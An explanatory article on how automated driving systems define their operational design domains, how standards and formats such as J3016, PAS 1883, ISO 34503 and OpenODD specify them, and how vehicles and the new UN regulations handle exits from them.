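# How automated driving systems define their operating conditions and detect when those conditions no longer hold

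## What is an operational design domain, and what happens when a vehicle leaves it?

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform the entire task of driving a road vehicle, at least under certain conditions. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers designed it for, such as particular types of road, a range of speeds, some kinds of weather, or daylight only. Driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises at all times, also have an ODD. Conditions change during a trip, so a person or a machine has to notice when the vehicle has left its ODD and respond.

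A manufacturer might design a driving system for clear weather and exclude dense fog. If a car using that system enters a fog bank on a motorway, the system's level of automation determines who must notice and who must respond. The engineering society SAE International defines the generally used scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016.

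If the car has a Level 2 system, both duties fall to the driver. The system holds the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. The driver watches the road, judges whether the system suits the conditions, and switches it off if it does not. The driver may get no warning. Manufacturers design Level 3 and Level 4 systems to monitor and enforce their own ODD limits, but J3016 contains no such expectation for Levels 1 and 2. A Level 2 car can therefore keep steering into the fog as long as its cameras detect lane lines, and still meet the definition of Level 2.

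At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat need not supervise, so the system must determine when it is about to exceed its ODD. It must then issue a takeover request (a "request to intervene" in SAE International's wording) early enough for that person to act, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds in the meantime. The person either drives manually or brings the car to a stop. J3016 requires this "fallback-ready user" only to be receptive, which is less demanding than monitoring. SAE International compares receptivity to becoming aware of a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which a person can do without having monitored either. If nobody takes over, the vehicle may be able to take a last-resort action, such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lamps on, though this is risky on a motorway in dense fog.

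At Level 4 the system must both detect the fog and respond to it. It may invite a passenger to take over driving, but nobody has to accept; the passenger may be asleep, or the car may be empty. If nobody takes over, the system brings the car to a stable stop, away from moving traffic if possible. It will probably have to drive some distance through the fog to reach a stopping place, and J3016 allows an ADS to operate temporarily outside its ODD while it carries out such a response.

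Few drivers have experienced the Level 3 version of this example. Until recently, Level 3 systems on German roads worked only in good weather, on approved motorways and at up to 60 km/h, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). Mercedes-Benz has since raised its limit to 95 km/h, so the car in the example would have been outside that ODD before it reached the fog. Buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a feature that regularly deactivated. BMW is dropping its system from the 7 Series in 2026, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Both companies are focusing on more capable Level 2 systems, some of them hands-free, in which the driver is again responsible for noticing the fog.

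Drivers may not realise that they have that job. At a time when no Level 3 car was yet on sale in Europe, 92% of consumers there thought that self-driving cars were already available to buy, according to a figure cited in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (2026), Kim, Novakazi and colleagues' review of criticisms of J3016. The review also reports that people find the two ends of the scale clear and the middle confusing. A hands-free Level 2 car and a Level 3 car feel much alike from the driver's seat, but they differ largely in whether the driver or the system has to notice when the car leaves its operational design domain.

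### The vocabulary of J3016

J3016 defines the dynamic driving task as everything a driver does in real time: steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task excludes strategic choices about whether, when and where to travel. Deciding to keep a robotaxi in the depot on a foggy morning is therefore not part of the driving task, although it may be the most effective precaution.

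Object and event detection and response consists of monitoring the surroundings and responding to them. Level 2 systems do a little of this, such as braking for a slower car ahead, but the driver has to handle the events they cannot recognise. The levels depend on how designers divide these duties between human and machine.

| Level | SAE International's name | Steering and speed | Object and event detection and response | Fallback | ODD |
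|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
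| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

On SAE International's scale, only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. The name "driver assistance" officially belongs to Level 1, but people also commonly use it for Level 2, where most disputes about it arise. The car industry calls its newer hands-free systems "Level 2+", but SAE rejects fractional and qualified levels.

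The ODD covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that operates only within a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. A feature has a single ODD, which may include many conditions, and it works as designed only when all of them hold. Engineers have developed taxonomies of these conditions to make the lists more systematic.

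An ODD exit occurs when one or more of the conditions stop holding. This can happen even when driving gets easier, as when traffic clears and a system designed for motorway traffic jams leaves its ODD. A brief lapse does not always count as an exit. SAE International describes a Level 3 system that requires visible lane lines. When the lines are faded for a short stretch, the system continues by using its map, its other sensors and the path of the car ahead. When the lines later disappear for longer, it issues a takeover request. In J3016 the ADS determines when a change in conditions calls for a response, so the system's own software helps determine which lapses count as exits. In the fog example, a thin patch lasting two seconds might not count. Anyone trying to establish whether a car was inside its ODD when it crashed will need to know how its designers treated such lapses.

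Fallback is the response to an ODD exit or to a system failure that prevents normal driving. Either a person takes over driving, or a person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. SAE International's J3016 taxonomy defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The 2016 edition required the condition to reduce crash risk but did not require the vehicle to be stopped. The current definition does not specify where the vehicle must stop, so stopping in its lane or returning to the depot can qualify.

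The April 2021 edition of J3016 is still current, as is the first edition of ISO/SAE's technically equivalent *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). DIN, the German standards institute, lists a successor draft that committees began in August 2023.

### Design intent and actual ability

An ODD records the conditions a manufacturer designed a system for and does not measure what the vehicle can do. According to SAE International, manufacturers likewise assign driving automation levels, nobody measures them, and no complete set of tests could verify one. A system designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even if it meets a road it cannot drive, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still classified as the fallback-ready user.

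The manufacturer also determines the ODD, and its reasons need not be technical. A limit may reflect a weak sensor or the vehicle's design, but it may also reflect expected revenue or how much risk the company will accept. For example, a robotaxi operator might exclude a neighbouring town because its cars drive badly there or because the town has too few customers, and the boundary on the map would look the same in either case.

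Evidence that the vehicle can drive safely must therefore come from elsewhere. In *Defining the operating environment*, practical guidance from the University of York, Hawkins asks manufacturers to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, with or without human help. A manufacturer that cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough inside the ODD may have to narrow the ODD. For instance, if the cameras work poorly in bright, low sun, the ODD should specify lighting conditions. On this view, being inside the ODD does not excuse a car involved in an incident, because the manufacturer had undertaken to show that it would drive safely there.

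Inside the ODD, a system that relies on neural networks can still fail in more than one way. Such networks learn from examples that never match the ODD exactly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the possible situations into regions, using the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. W is everything the system could encounter in the world, and C is the part of W that lies within the ODD. Training produces a model whose region of competence, M, only approximates C. M also contains pockets, B, where the model still makes errors.

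A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C. The detector was not designed to read it, so the driving system should recognise that the car has left its ODD and fall back.

A rare European sign with only a handful of pictures in the training set lies inside C but outside M. The car is where its manufacturer said it could drive, but the training set has too few pictures of the sign. Engineers can collect more pictures or narrow the ODD. Until they do, a check of the written conditions won't detect the problem, because the road, weather and speed are all within the ODD.

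In the remaining case, the training data covered the sign, but the detector never learned it because its developers had tuned the training for the best overall score. This sign falls in B. The fault lies in the model or in how its developers trained it, so more pictures of the sign may not help.

Hodge and colleagues describe both the rare sign and the unlearned one as out-of-distribution (OOD) with respect to the model. More usually, OOD means sensor data unlike the data on which a network was trained. A detector that compares new images with the training set may flag the rare sign, but it is much less likely to flag a sign that appeared in training and that the network still misreads. The two cases will often be hard to separate in practice, because whether forty pictures were too few or the network learned poorly from them can be a matter of degree.

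The same scheme applies to the motorway. Dense fog was outside the ODD from the start. If the manufacturer had permitted light fog but trained the network mostly on clear days, a car that missed a stationary lorry in light fog would have been inside its ODD, but its network would have had too little training data for those conditions. If the training set had contained plenty of lorries in light fog, the same miss would point to a problem with the model. All three crashes would have happened in fog and might look identical from the roadside.

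The scheme simplifies in at least two ways. It does not show that a system may perform well outside its ODD, as it would where a company set the boundary for commercial reasons. It also equates C with W at Level 5, which implies that a fully automated car could cope with the whole world. But under J3016, a Level 5 system has no design restrictions on weather, time of day or location within its region, yet it only has to match what a typically skilled human driver can manage. In a white-out snowstorm or on a flooded road, it too would pull over and wait.

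### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A vehicle's safety case depends on operating assumptions, which are all the things it takes as true about the road, weather, traffic, vehicle or outside support. The ODD contains only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. Hawkins warns that the assurance process may never consider a condition missing from the ODD, which can lead to an unanticipated hazard. Published lists of ODD attributes help because they overlap considerably and capture the known issues, but none guarantees completeness. Hawkins thinks infrastructure and communications need particular care. Kim and colleagues report a related criticism of J3016, that it offers little on the environments and infrastructure automated vehicles need.

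An ODD can depend on conditions it doesn't list, such as working traffic lights. An urban ODD might specify the streets, permitted speeds and acceptable weather without stating that the signals must have power. In a power cut, the car would still be inside its written ODD, but its designers may not have planned for the situation, and a monitor that checks only the listed conditions would not detect it. Assumptions about the vehicle can also fail undetected. Hodge and colleagues mention several causes of unfamiliar input, including cameras that start to produce blurred images and software that reads a temperature as Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

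Driverless fleets also rely on remote assistance, in which staff advise a vehicle from a distance without driving it. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks within its ODD, cannot find a way past, and contacts a remote assistant, who supplies a new path. So a vehicle can be inside its ODD and still be unable to continue alone. Formally, its safety does not depend on the reply, because a Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without help; a system that sometimes needed a remote human to perform the fallback would be Level 3. But a vehicle that waits ten minutes in front of roadworks obstructs everyone behind it, including ambulances. The fleet therefore operates on the assumption that staff will answer promptly and correctly, even if no ODD mentions it.

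In August 2026, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published voluntary guidance on how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants (AVSC, 2026). The guidance also addresses the assistants' well-being and the design of their screens. Writing everything down is not a complete answer, however, because, as Hawkins points out, very detailed ODD descriptions become large and intractable. Hawkins recommends starting with a coarse description and adding detail where it proves to affect the vehicle, based partly on operating experience.

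In March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped suddenly on the streets of Wuhan, temporarily trapping passengers and disrupting traffic but causing no crashes or injuries, according to *China regulará los vehículos autónomos para garantizar que operen con seguridad* (ABC Color, 2026). The only cause given was a "system error", which leaves open whether any of the cars had left its ODD. A stop that is harmless for one car may cause harm when a hundred cars stop together, but J3016 defines the minimal risk condition for one vehicle at a time.

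## How is an operating domain written down so that a machine can check it?

A manufacturer can describe an ODD in a phrase such as "motorways in good weather". Most drivers will roughly understand it, but a program cannot apply it until somebody has decided how much rain still counts as good weather, how to measure that rain, and whether a slip road is part of the motorway. Engineers can draw on taxonomies, which list the conditions that may matter and give units for them, and then use a definition format, which is a grammar for stating which of those conditions a particular system accepts.

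### Taxonomies and formats

The UK standards body BSI published *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), which engineers usually call PAS 1883. It sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions, tunnels, street lights and roadworks. Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air, light, and radio and satellite connections. Dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle, including its speed.

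Each group is divided into finer categories, and anyone who accepts a category accepts everything below it. A manufacturer that lists "roundabouts" without further detail has accepted normal, compact, double, large and mini roundabouts, with and without traffic signals. Many of the finer categories have units or thresholds.

| Group | Attribute | Measurement in PAS 1883 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Lane width | Metres; one sample ODD requires at least 3.7 m |
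| Environmental conditions | Rain | Light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, cloudburst above that |
| Environmental conditions | Wind | Average speed in m/s, preferably over 2 to 10 minutes, plus the peak 3-second gust |
| Environmental conditions | Snowfall | Light if a person can see more than 1 km, moderate from 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
| Environmental conditions | Fog | The distance in metres over which a standard light beam falls to 5% of its strength |
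| Environmental conditions | Light | Day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic | Density, volume, flow rate and types of road user |

The bands for rain are optional, but the unit is mandatory. Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so Khastgir also requires any rain threshold to specify the period and area over which rain is measured. Without them, a limit of 7.6 mm/h might refer to a rain gauge reading averaged over one minute or to the average across a square on a weather radar map, and the same shower could be within the limit by one measure and over it by the other.

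The sample definitions in PAS 1883 show that a sensible intention can be written as a faulty rule. One sample allows curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which a program would interpret as a radius of less than two millimetres. Khastgir presumably meant a curvature of at most 1/500 per metre, which is a radius of at least 500 metres. Another sample, from the Capri project's off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, is written both as a checklist and in sentences. The checklist accepts snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", but the sentences accept both without mentioning depth.

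PAS 1883 formed the basis for an international standard, ISO 34503, first published in August 2023 (ISO, 2023). It keeps that document's three groups and adds requirements for the definition itself, such as objective boundaries and explicit inclusions, exclusions and conditions. It does not cover how to test or monitor the attributes. ISO still lists the first edition as the published one.

BSI has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to using the international standard, ISO 34503. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) describes the new edition, which gives more examples and drops the material that ISO 34503 replaced. According to the scope note in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide explains how to describe wind and rain in space and time. A reference to "PAS 1883" needs a year, because the 2020 edition is a specification and the 2025 edition is guidance.

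The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, took a lighter approach in April 2020 with a lexicon of common terms and a framework for applying them. This helps companies use the same words for the same conditions, but a program also needs a fixed structure it can read. OpenODD, a format from ASAM, an association of car manufacturers, suppliers and research institutes, provides that structure. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 and now maintains it through small, continuing changes. OpenODD users write rules over an existing list of conditions. The format is not meant to be another taxonomy, as Shakeri (2024), a researcher at the German Aerospace Center, points out.

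An earlier ASAM concept paper proposed rules such as `SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain`. The released version supports several notations, including spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. Users can translate a definition from one notation into another. A company can use a single definition to select test cases, plan routes and check conditions during a trip. If it used three separate descriptions, it might test the vehicle for one set of conditions and deploy it in another.

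### Conditions that nobody listed

A definition can be restrictive, so that everything it does not list is outside the ODD, or permissive, so that everything it does not exclude is inside. The names are easy to confuse because a restrictive definition is a list of what is permitted. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), a paper from the UK transport innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, defines both terms carefully but swaps them in a later paragraph.

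The choice between a restrictive and a permissive reading matters most when a definition has gaps. One sample checklist in PAS 1883 covers road types, lanes, slopes, surfaces and signs but omits weather. A restrictive reading forbids anything unlisted, so the vehicle could never drive because there is always some weather, while a permissive reading would let it drive in torrential rain. ASAM's concept paper therefore requires every definition to state which mode and taxonomy it uses, and recommends restrictive as the overall default. Individual rules can still combine the two modes, as in "rural roads except motorways".

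A condition missing from the taxonomy is harder to handle. The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 has entries for junctions with signals but none for signals without power. Under a restrictive definition, Connected Places Catapult treats such a condition as outside the ODD because nobody designed the system for it. Under a permissive definition, its status is undefined. Whoever wrote the definition had no term for excluding unpowered signals, so their absence from the list of exclusions doesn't show whether the system was designed to handle them.

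A restrictive definition excludes dead traffic signals by not listing them, but a program that checks only the listed attributes will miss them. Connected Places Catapult suggests adding an "other" category at each level of the taxonomy, so that a definition can explicitly exclude, for example, all unusual junctions. The program then has a variable to check, provided the vehicle can recognise an unusual junction.

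Updates to a taxonomy can also change what a definition allows without anyone editing it. Suppose a new edition adds electric scooters as a type of road user. An old permissive definition now accepts scooters, although nobody designed the system for them. An old restrictive definition excludes them, so engineers who use it to select test scenarios will leave out every scenario with a scooter, even though the car may still meet scooters. Because either kind of definition can cause a hazardous error, Connected Places Catapult recommends tying each definition to one version of the taxonomy and having software check the version before using the definition.

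### The ODD as a set

The rules become precise once an ODD is treated as a set of situations. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, starts from attributes, each with a set D of possible values. Road type might be motorway, regional or rural, and the presence of a pedestrian might be true or false. The operational domain (OD) is the set of all combinations of values:

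OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The two attributes just mentioned give six combinations. Adding speed, which can be any real number, makes the set infinite, so nobody can write it out in full. Engineers instead write a specification, a finite collection of statements such as "speed < 60 km/h", joined by "and" and "not". Any situation s, meaning one combination of values at a particular time and place, makes the specification either true or false. The ODD is the part of the operational domain for which it is true:

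ODD = { s ∈ OD : Spec(s) = true }

To monitor the ODD, the vehicle evaluates the specification using its current sensor readings. If the result is true, the vehicle is inside the ODD.

Shakeri illustrates the method with a system for motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", up to a speed of 60 km/h. In symbols this becomes:

(road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

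The translation changes the meaning in two places. A car travelling at exactly 60 km/h satisfies the sentence but not the formula. The sentence also requires that pedestrians be prohibited, whereas the formula requires that none be present. If a motorist leaves a broken-down car and walks along the hard shoulder of a motorway, pedestrians are still prohibited there, but one is present. An approaching car is then inside its ODD under the sentence but outside it under the formula. Connected Places Catapult discusses the same choice and concludes that a definition may need both the road rules and the expected behaviour, because neither reliably implies the other.

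Sets also make it possible to compare a vehicle's ODD with the conditions in which it will have to work, which ISO 34503 calls the target operational domain. In an example from ASAM's concept paper, the target domain is a city with traffic at up to 60 km/h, sometimes dense, and with cyclists, fog and snow. The vehicle's ODD covers speeds up to 50 km/h, medium traffic, sun and rain, and excludes cyclists. The difference in speed doesn't necessarily rule the vehicle out, since a car that drives at 50 km/h may still cope with others doing 60. But the ODD doesn't cover cyclists, dense traffic, fog or snow, so ASAM concludes that the vehicle is not allowed to drive itself in that city.

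### A motorway ODD, worked through

A fuller motorway definition might look like this. The figures are illustrative, but the rain thresholds are the upper limits of light and moderate rain in PAS 1883.

```
road = motorway
AND speed ≤ 110 km/h
AND rain ≤ 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute
AND visibility ≥ 200 m
AND both lane lines detected
AND NOT (rain > 2.5 mm/h AND speed > 80 km/h)
```

The last line links two attributes by limiting the car to 80 km/h in anything more than light rain. Checklists don't easily accommodate such a rule because each row covers one attribute. Shakeri leaves conditional statements to later work, but this rule can be written using only "and" and "not".

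| | Situation A | Situation B | Situation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Motorway | Motorway | Motorway |
| Speed | 100 km/h | 100 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Rain | 1 mm/h | 5 mm/h | 5 mm/h |
| Visibility | 2,000 m | 800 m | Unknown |
| Lane lines | Both detected | Both detected | Both detected |
| Result | True | False | Unknown |

In situation A every line is true, so the car is inside its ODD. In situation B the car meets the first five conditions but is driving too fast for the rain, so the whole expression is false and the car is outside its ODD. If it slows to 80 km/h, it is back inside. The car can therefore reverse some ODD exits itself, without a takeover or a stop.

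In situation C the car has no value for visibility, perhaps because dirt covers a sensor. The other lines are all true, so the result depends on the missing value. If the car had also lost the lane lines, the result would have been false regardless of visibility, because one false line is enough.

Shakeri's scheme assumes that every relevant attribute has a value, and ASAM's concept paper requires every uncertain case to end up either in or out. Designers therefore need a rule for unknown values. If they treat an unknown value as outside the domain, a dirty sensor will end automated driving on a clear day, but if they treat it as inside, the car may continue into fog. They could also use the last known value for a few seconds, but they would have to choose how long, and fog can thicken in that time.

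The expression also doesn't account for duration. It becomes false the moment a lane line fades, whereas SAE International's Level 3 example allowed the system to continue through a short stretch of faded lines. To reproduce that behaviour, the definition would need a time or distance limit for missing lines. Shakeri mentions such intervals as future work. Until designers add them, part of the real boundary is set in the monitoring software rather than in the written ODD.

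### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts usually choose an ODD's thresholds early in development, when they may not know how the conditions affect one another. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead derive the ODD later, from data recorded during operation.

Each recorded situation becomes a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. The method places a bell-shaped function around every point, equal to 1 at the point and falling towards 0 with distance. For a new situation x, each recorded point i contributes an affinity αᵢ(x), and the method combines them:

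α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

If two nearby points contribute 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A situation counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. Engineers decide what share of acceptable situations can be wrongly excluded, and the method uses held-out recordings to set the threshold to match. If engineers also have examples known to lie outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby functions until the affinity at each example is low enough.

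Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew. They compared it with a simpler approach that draws the smallest convex boundary around the data, which also encloses any hollows. On a banana-shaped domain, the new method scored 0.775 for overlap with the true region, where 1 is a perfect match, and the convex boundary scored 0.338. On a ring, the two scored almost the same, but the convex boundary included the hole in the middle.

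The real-world test used two experimental aircraft collision-avoidance systems, a vertical one that recommends climbing or descending, with 622,110 recorded states, and a horizontal one that recommends turning, with 385,925. The researchers checked a million new samples for each system against its known ODD. More than 99% of the samples the method accepted belonged to the ODD. But at thresholds meant to exclude 10% of acceptable situations, it accepted only 59% of the samples inside the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's.

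The gap arises because the 10% target applies to situations resembling the recordings, but the test samples also covered parts of the ODD that the recorded flights never visited. A monitor of this kind in a car might work well on the car's usual routes but raise frequent false alarms on acceptable new ones. This is a guess until someone repeats the test with driving data.

In another test on the vertical system, the researchers removed a whole region from the data and measured how often each method wrongly accepted situations from it. The convex boundary accepted 54.7% of them, and the new method accepted 4.2%. The new method's rate fell to 0.55% after the researchers added recorded points from the region as known exclusions. This improvement depended on knowing where the forbidden region was, and the method gives no guarantee about unsafe regions that nobody has sampled.

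Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their ODD shows where data are dense rather than where operation is safe. The derived ODD will include driving too fast in heavy rain if a fleet has often done so without crashing, and it will exclude safe conditions that were not recorded. They recommend the method as a supplement to expert judgement, and it seems most useful for finding combinations that experts overlooked.

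### Why no list is complete

Neither experts nor data can produce a complete ODD. ISO 34503 states that no practical definition will cover every attribute or occurrence where a system operates. In 2019, Koopman and Fratrik tried to be comprehensive and, according to Shakeri, listed many factors, including terrain and environmental conditions. Several difficulties would remain even with a longer list.

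Attributes interact, which makes an operating domain harder to write down. PAS 1883 gives the example of a system that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain, and it calls for developers to consider combinations such as heavy rain with strong wind. The number of combinations grows quickly. Six levels of rain (counting none), thirteen of wind, three of light and seven types of drivable area give 1,638 combinations, not counting traffic.

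Combinations also cause errors in testing. Connected Places Catapult imagines a vehicle that cannot turn right at roundabouts. Engineers might exclude every scenario that contains both a right turn and a roundabout from a database search. They could then lose an important test, such as a right turn at a T-junction followed by a left turn at a roundabout, even though the vehicle should be able to handle both. To avoid this error, the database has to record which manoeuvre happens at which junction, and existing scenario formats were not built for that.

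Some attributes are hard to measure from the vehicle. Shakeri mentions that some cars have no smoke detector. PAS 1883 grades snowfall by how far a person can see, which may not match how far a radar or laser sensor can detect an obstacle. Engineers can define weather limits by the weather's effect on sensors instead of its physical properties. These limits are easier for the car to check but harder to compare with a forecast, and they may differ between two sensors on the same car.

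Excluding rare objects from an ODD achieves little. Connected Places Catapult proposes that a Level 4 ODD should contain only conditions that can be predicted before the vehicle commits to entering them. These include night and rural roads, but not being overtaken on a multi-lane road, which can happen at any moment. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer gains nothing by excluding mattresses from a motorway ODD, because the car would already be on the motorway when it met one and would have to respond safely even if it could not identify the object.

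Nobody can show that a taxonomy includes everything, so ASAM measures a definition's completeness against a stated reference taxonomy. Software can then check that the definition places every entry in that taxonomy either inside or outside the operating domain. This can catch forgotten rows, such as the missing weather in the PAS 1883 sample, but not entries that the taxonomy itself lacks.

A geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, works better for fixed features. If a company has surveyed every road in its area and found no level crossings, it does not need to describe them. But a geofence does not cover weather or traffic, and roads change. Connected Places Catapult therefore wants the definition to state which changes to the road network are acceptable and to treat any others as exits from the operational design domain (ODD).

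Some risk will remain even with a monitor, because any monitor has its own specification and can miss events outside it. Connected Places Catapult gives the example of an asteroid landing on a motorway, which no reasonable regulator would require a car to recognise. The regulator must judge whether the remaining risk is small enough. ISO asks for objective boundaries and for a fallback when the vehicle crosses one, but a fallback can begin only after the vehicle detects that something is wrong.

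## What must manufacturers declare, and what must vehicles recognise, by law?

Standards such as ISO 34503 are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for international vehicle standards, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving in general, in two texts with largely the same technical content. Both require manufacturers to describe the ODD, but neither includes a common taxonomy for doing so.

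UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Authorities in countries that apply the regulation will approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 treaty that also covers the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that GTR 26 is a template and that each country decides whether and how to write it into domestic law.

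Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had earlier estimated roughly a month in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which was too short for this regulation.

### Describing the ODD and responding to its limits

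Under the draft GTR, a manufacturer must describe the system's geographic limits, the types and condition of road, the speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users and traffic it can handle, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This list closely matches the three groups in PAS 1883.

The draft also requires the ADS to indicate immediately whether an attempt to switch it on has succeeded or failed. Otherwise, a driver who presses the button outside the ODD might stop watching the road, unaware that the system has not started.

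What a feature must do when it stops driving depends on whether it needs a fallback user, a person ready to take over. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the UN texts call a feature with a fallback user ADSF-1 and a feature without one ADSF-2. An ADSF-1 feature must verify that the user is ready before it hands over control. If the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. An ADSF-2 feature must reach that condition without a fallback user.

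Reasons for such a stop include ODD exits, collisions, faults and failed handovers, according to a British discussion paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A duty to fall back therefore implies a duty to monitor the ODD.

French traffic law is more explicit. DGITM (2022), the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, quotes article L319-3, which requires an automated system to issue a takeover request when its conditions of use no longer hold, or when it anticipates that they will probably stop holding during the manoeuvre. A system restricted to motorways would therefore have to warn the driver before the motorway ended. The duty to anticipate is harder to meet for weather than for roads, because maps don't show where fog will be.

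### A safety case instead of pass marks

Both UN texts require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GTR 26 sets no numerical performance standard, such as a maximum crash rate or a fog density that every vehicle must handle. The manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, with results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. An authority or assessor reviews the case. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, monitor its vehicles after sale and report significant safety events.

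Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach suits automated driving because every system has a different ODD. A fixed test would be useless if it put a motorway system on a roundabout or required a slow shuttle to travel at 110 km/h.

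The ODD determines much of the evidence that the manufacturer must produce. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several clauses of Regulation No. 185 on this point:

- Paragraph 7.3.2.14 requires manufacturers to explain how they chose test scenarios, including those in which the ADS has to start a fallback.
- Paragraph 7.3.2.16(a) requires test plans that cover the ODD and its boundaries, with the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage".
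- Paragraph 8.3.1.4(g) makes reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions a criterion for a robust safety case. These include conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the ODD.

Suppose a manufacturer declares that its motorway system needs visibility of at least 200 m. Tests on clear days would cover only the easy part of that ODD. The manufacturer would also need to test at about 200 m, where the system should still drive safely, and at perhaps 150 m, where it should fall back. Only the tests at 150 m would show whether the car detects that it has left its ODD, because the others take place inside it.

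The clauses do not specify how many such tests are enough. The manufacturer sets a target, and the assessor judges whether it is reasonable. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission proposed guidance for fallback tests that encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they chose and how many, and it removed references to statistical methods for assessing the sample size. Two authorities could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The drafters intend the guidance to make such differences less common.

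The clauses that Foretellix quotes from the regulation support only the conclusion that high mileage is not enough evidence. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring test coverage, goes further and concludes that miles driven are not evidence. But assessors have to consider road tests together with simulation and track tests, and a long road trial may well include conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

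Assessors can also run their own tests. Under another Commission proposal for the guidance, these could take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and could use simulation. Under a June 2026 proposal to amend the GTR text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would have to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. These limitations matter because a simulator that models fog poorly gives little evidence about how a car recognises fog, however many foggy trips it generates.

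After approval, the declared ODD may also affect which problems count as serious. SAE International proposed guidance under which a performance problem is an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one "within the declared ODD". A narrow reading could exclude failures just outside the boundary, such as a car that enters fog outside its ODD and drives on because it has not noticed. A broader reading would include them, since the manufacturer also undertook to show that the car can recognise the boundary.

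### What the drafters left for later

In May 2026 the drafting group listed an "ODD description taxonomy" among the subjects the original texts did not address. Without such a taxonomy, one manufacturer could state its fog limit as a distance in metres and another as a loss of sensor range, and an approval authority would struggle to compare the two. The authority would also lack the common reference list that ASAM's completeness check requires.

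The group has discussed smaller questions of vocabulary while writing a guidance document for the two texts. WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, proposed replacing "parameters" with "attributes and their respective values", because dependencies can exist between values as well as between attributes. The earlier example of a lower speed limit in moderate rain is a dependency between values, since it applies only to some amounts of rain.

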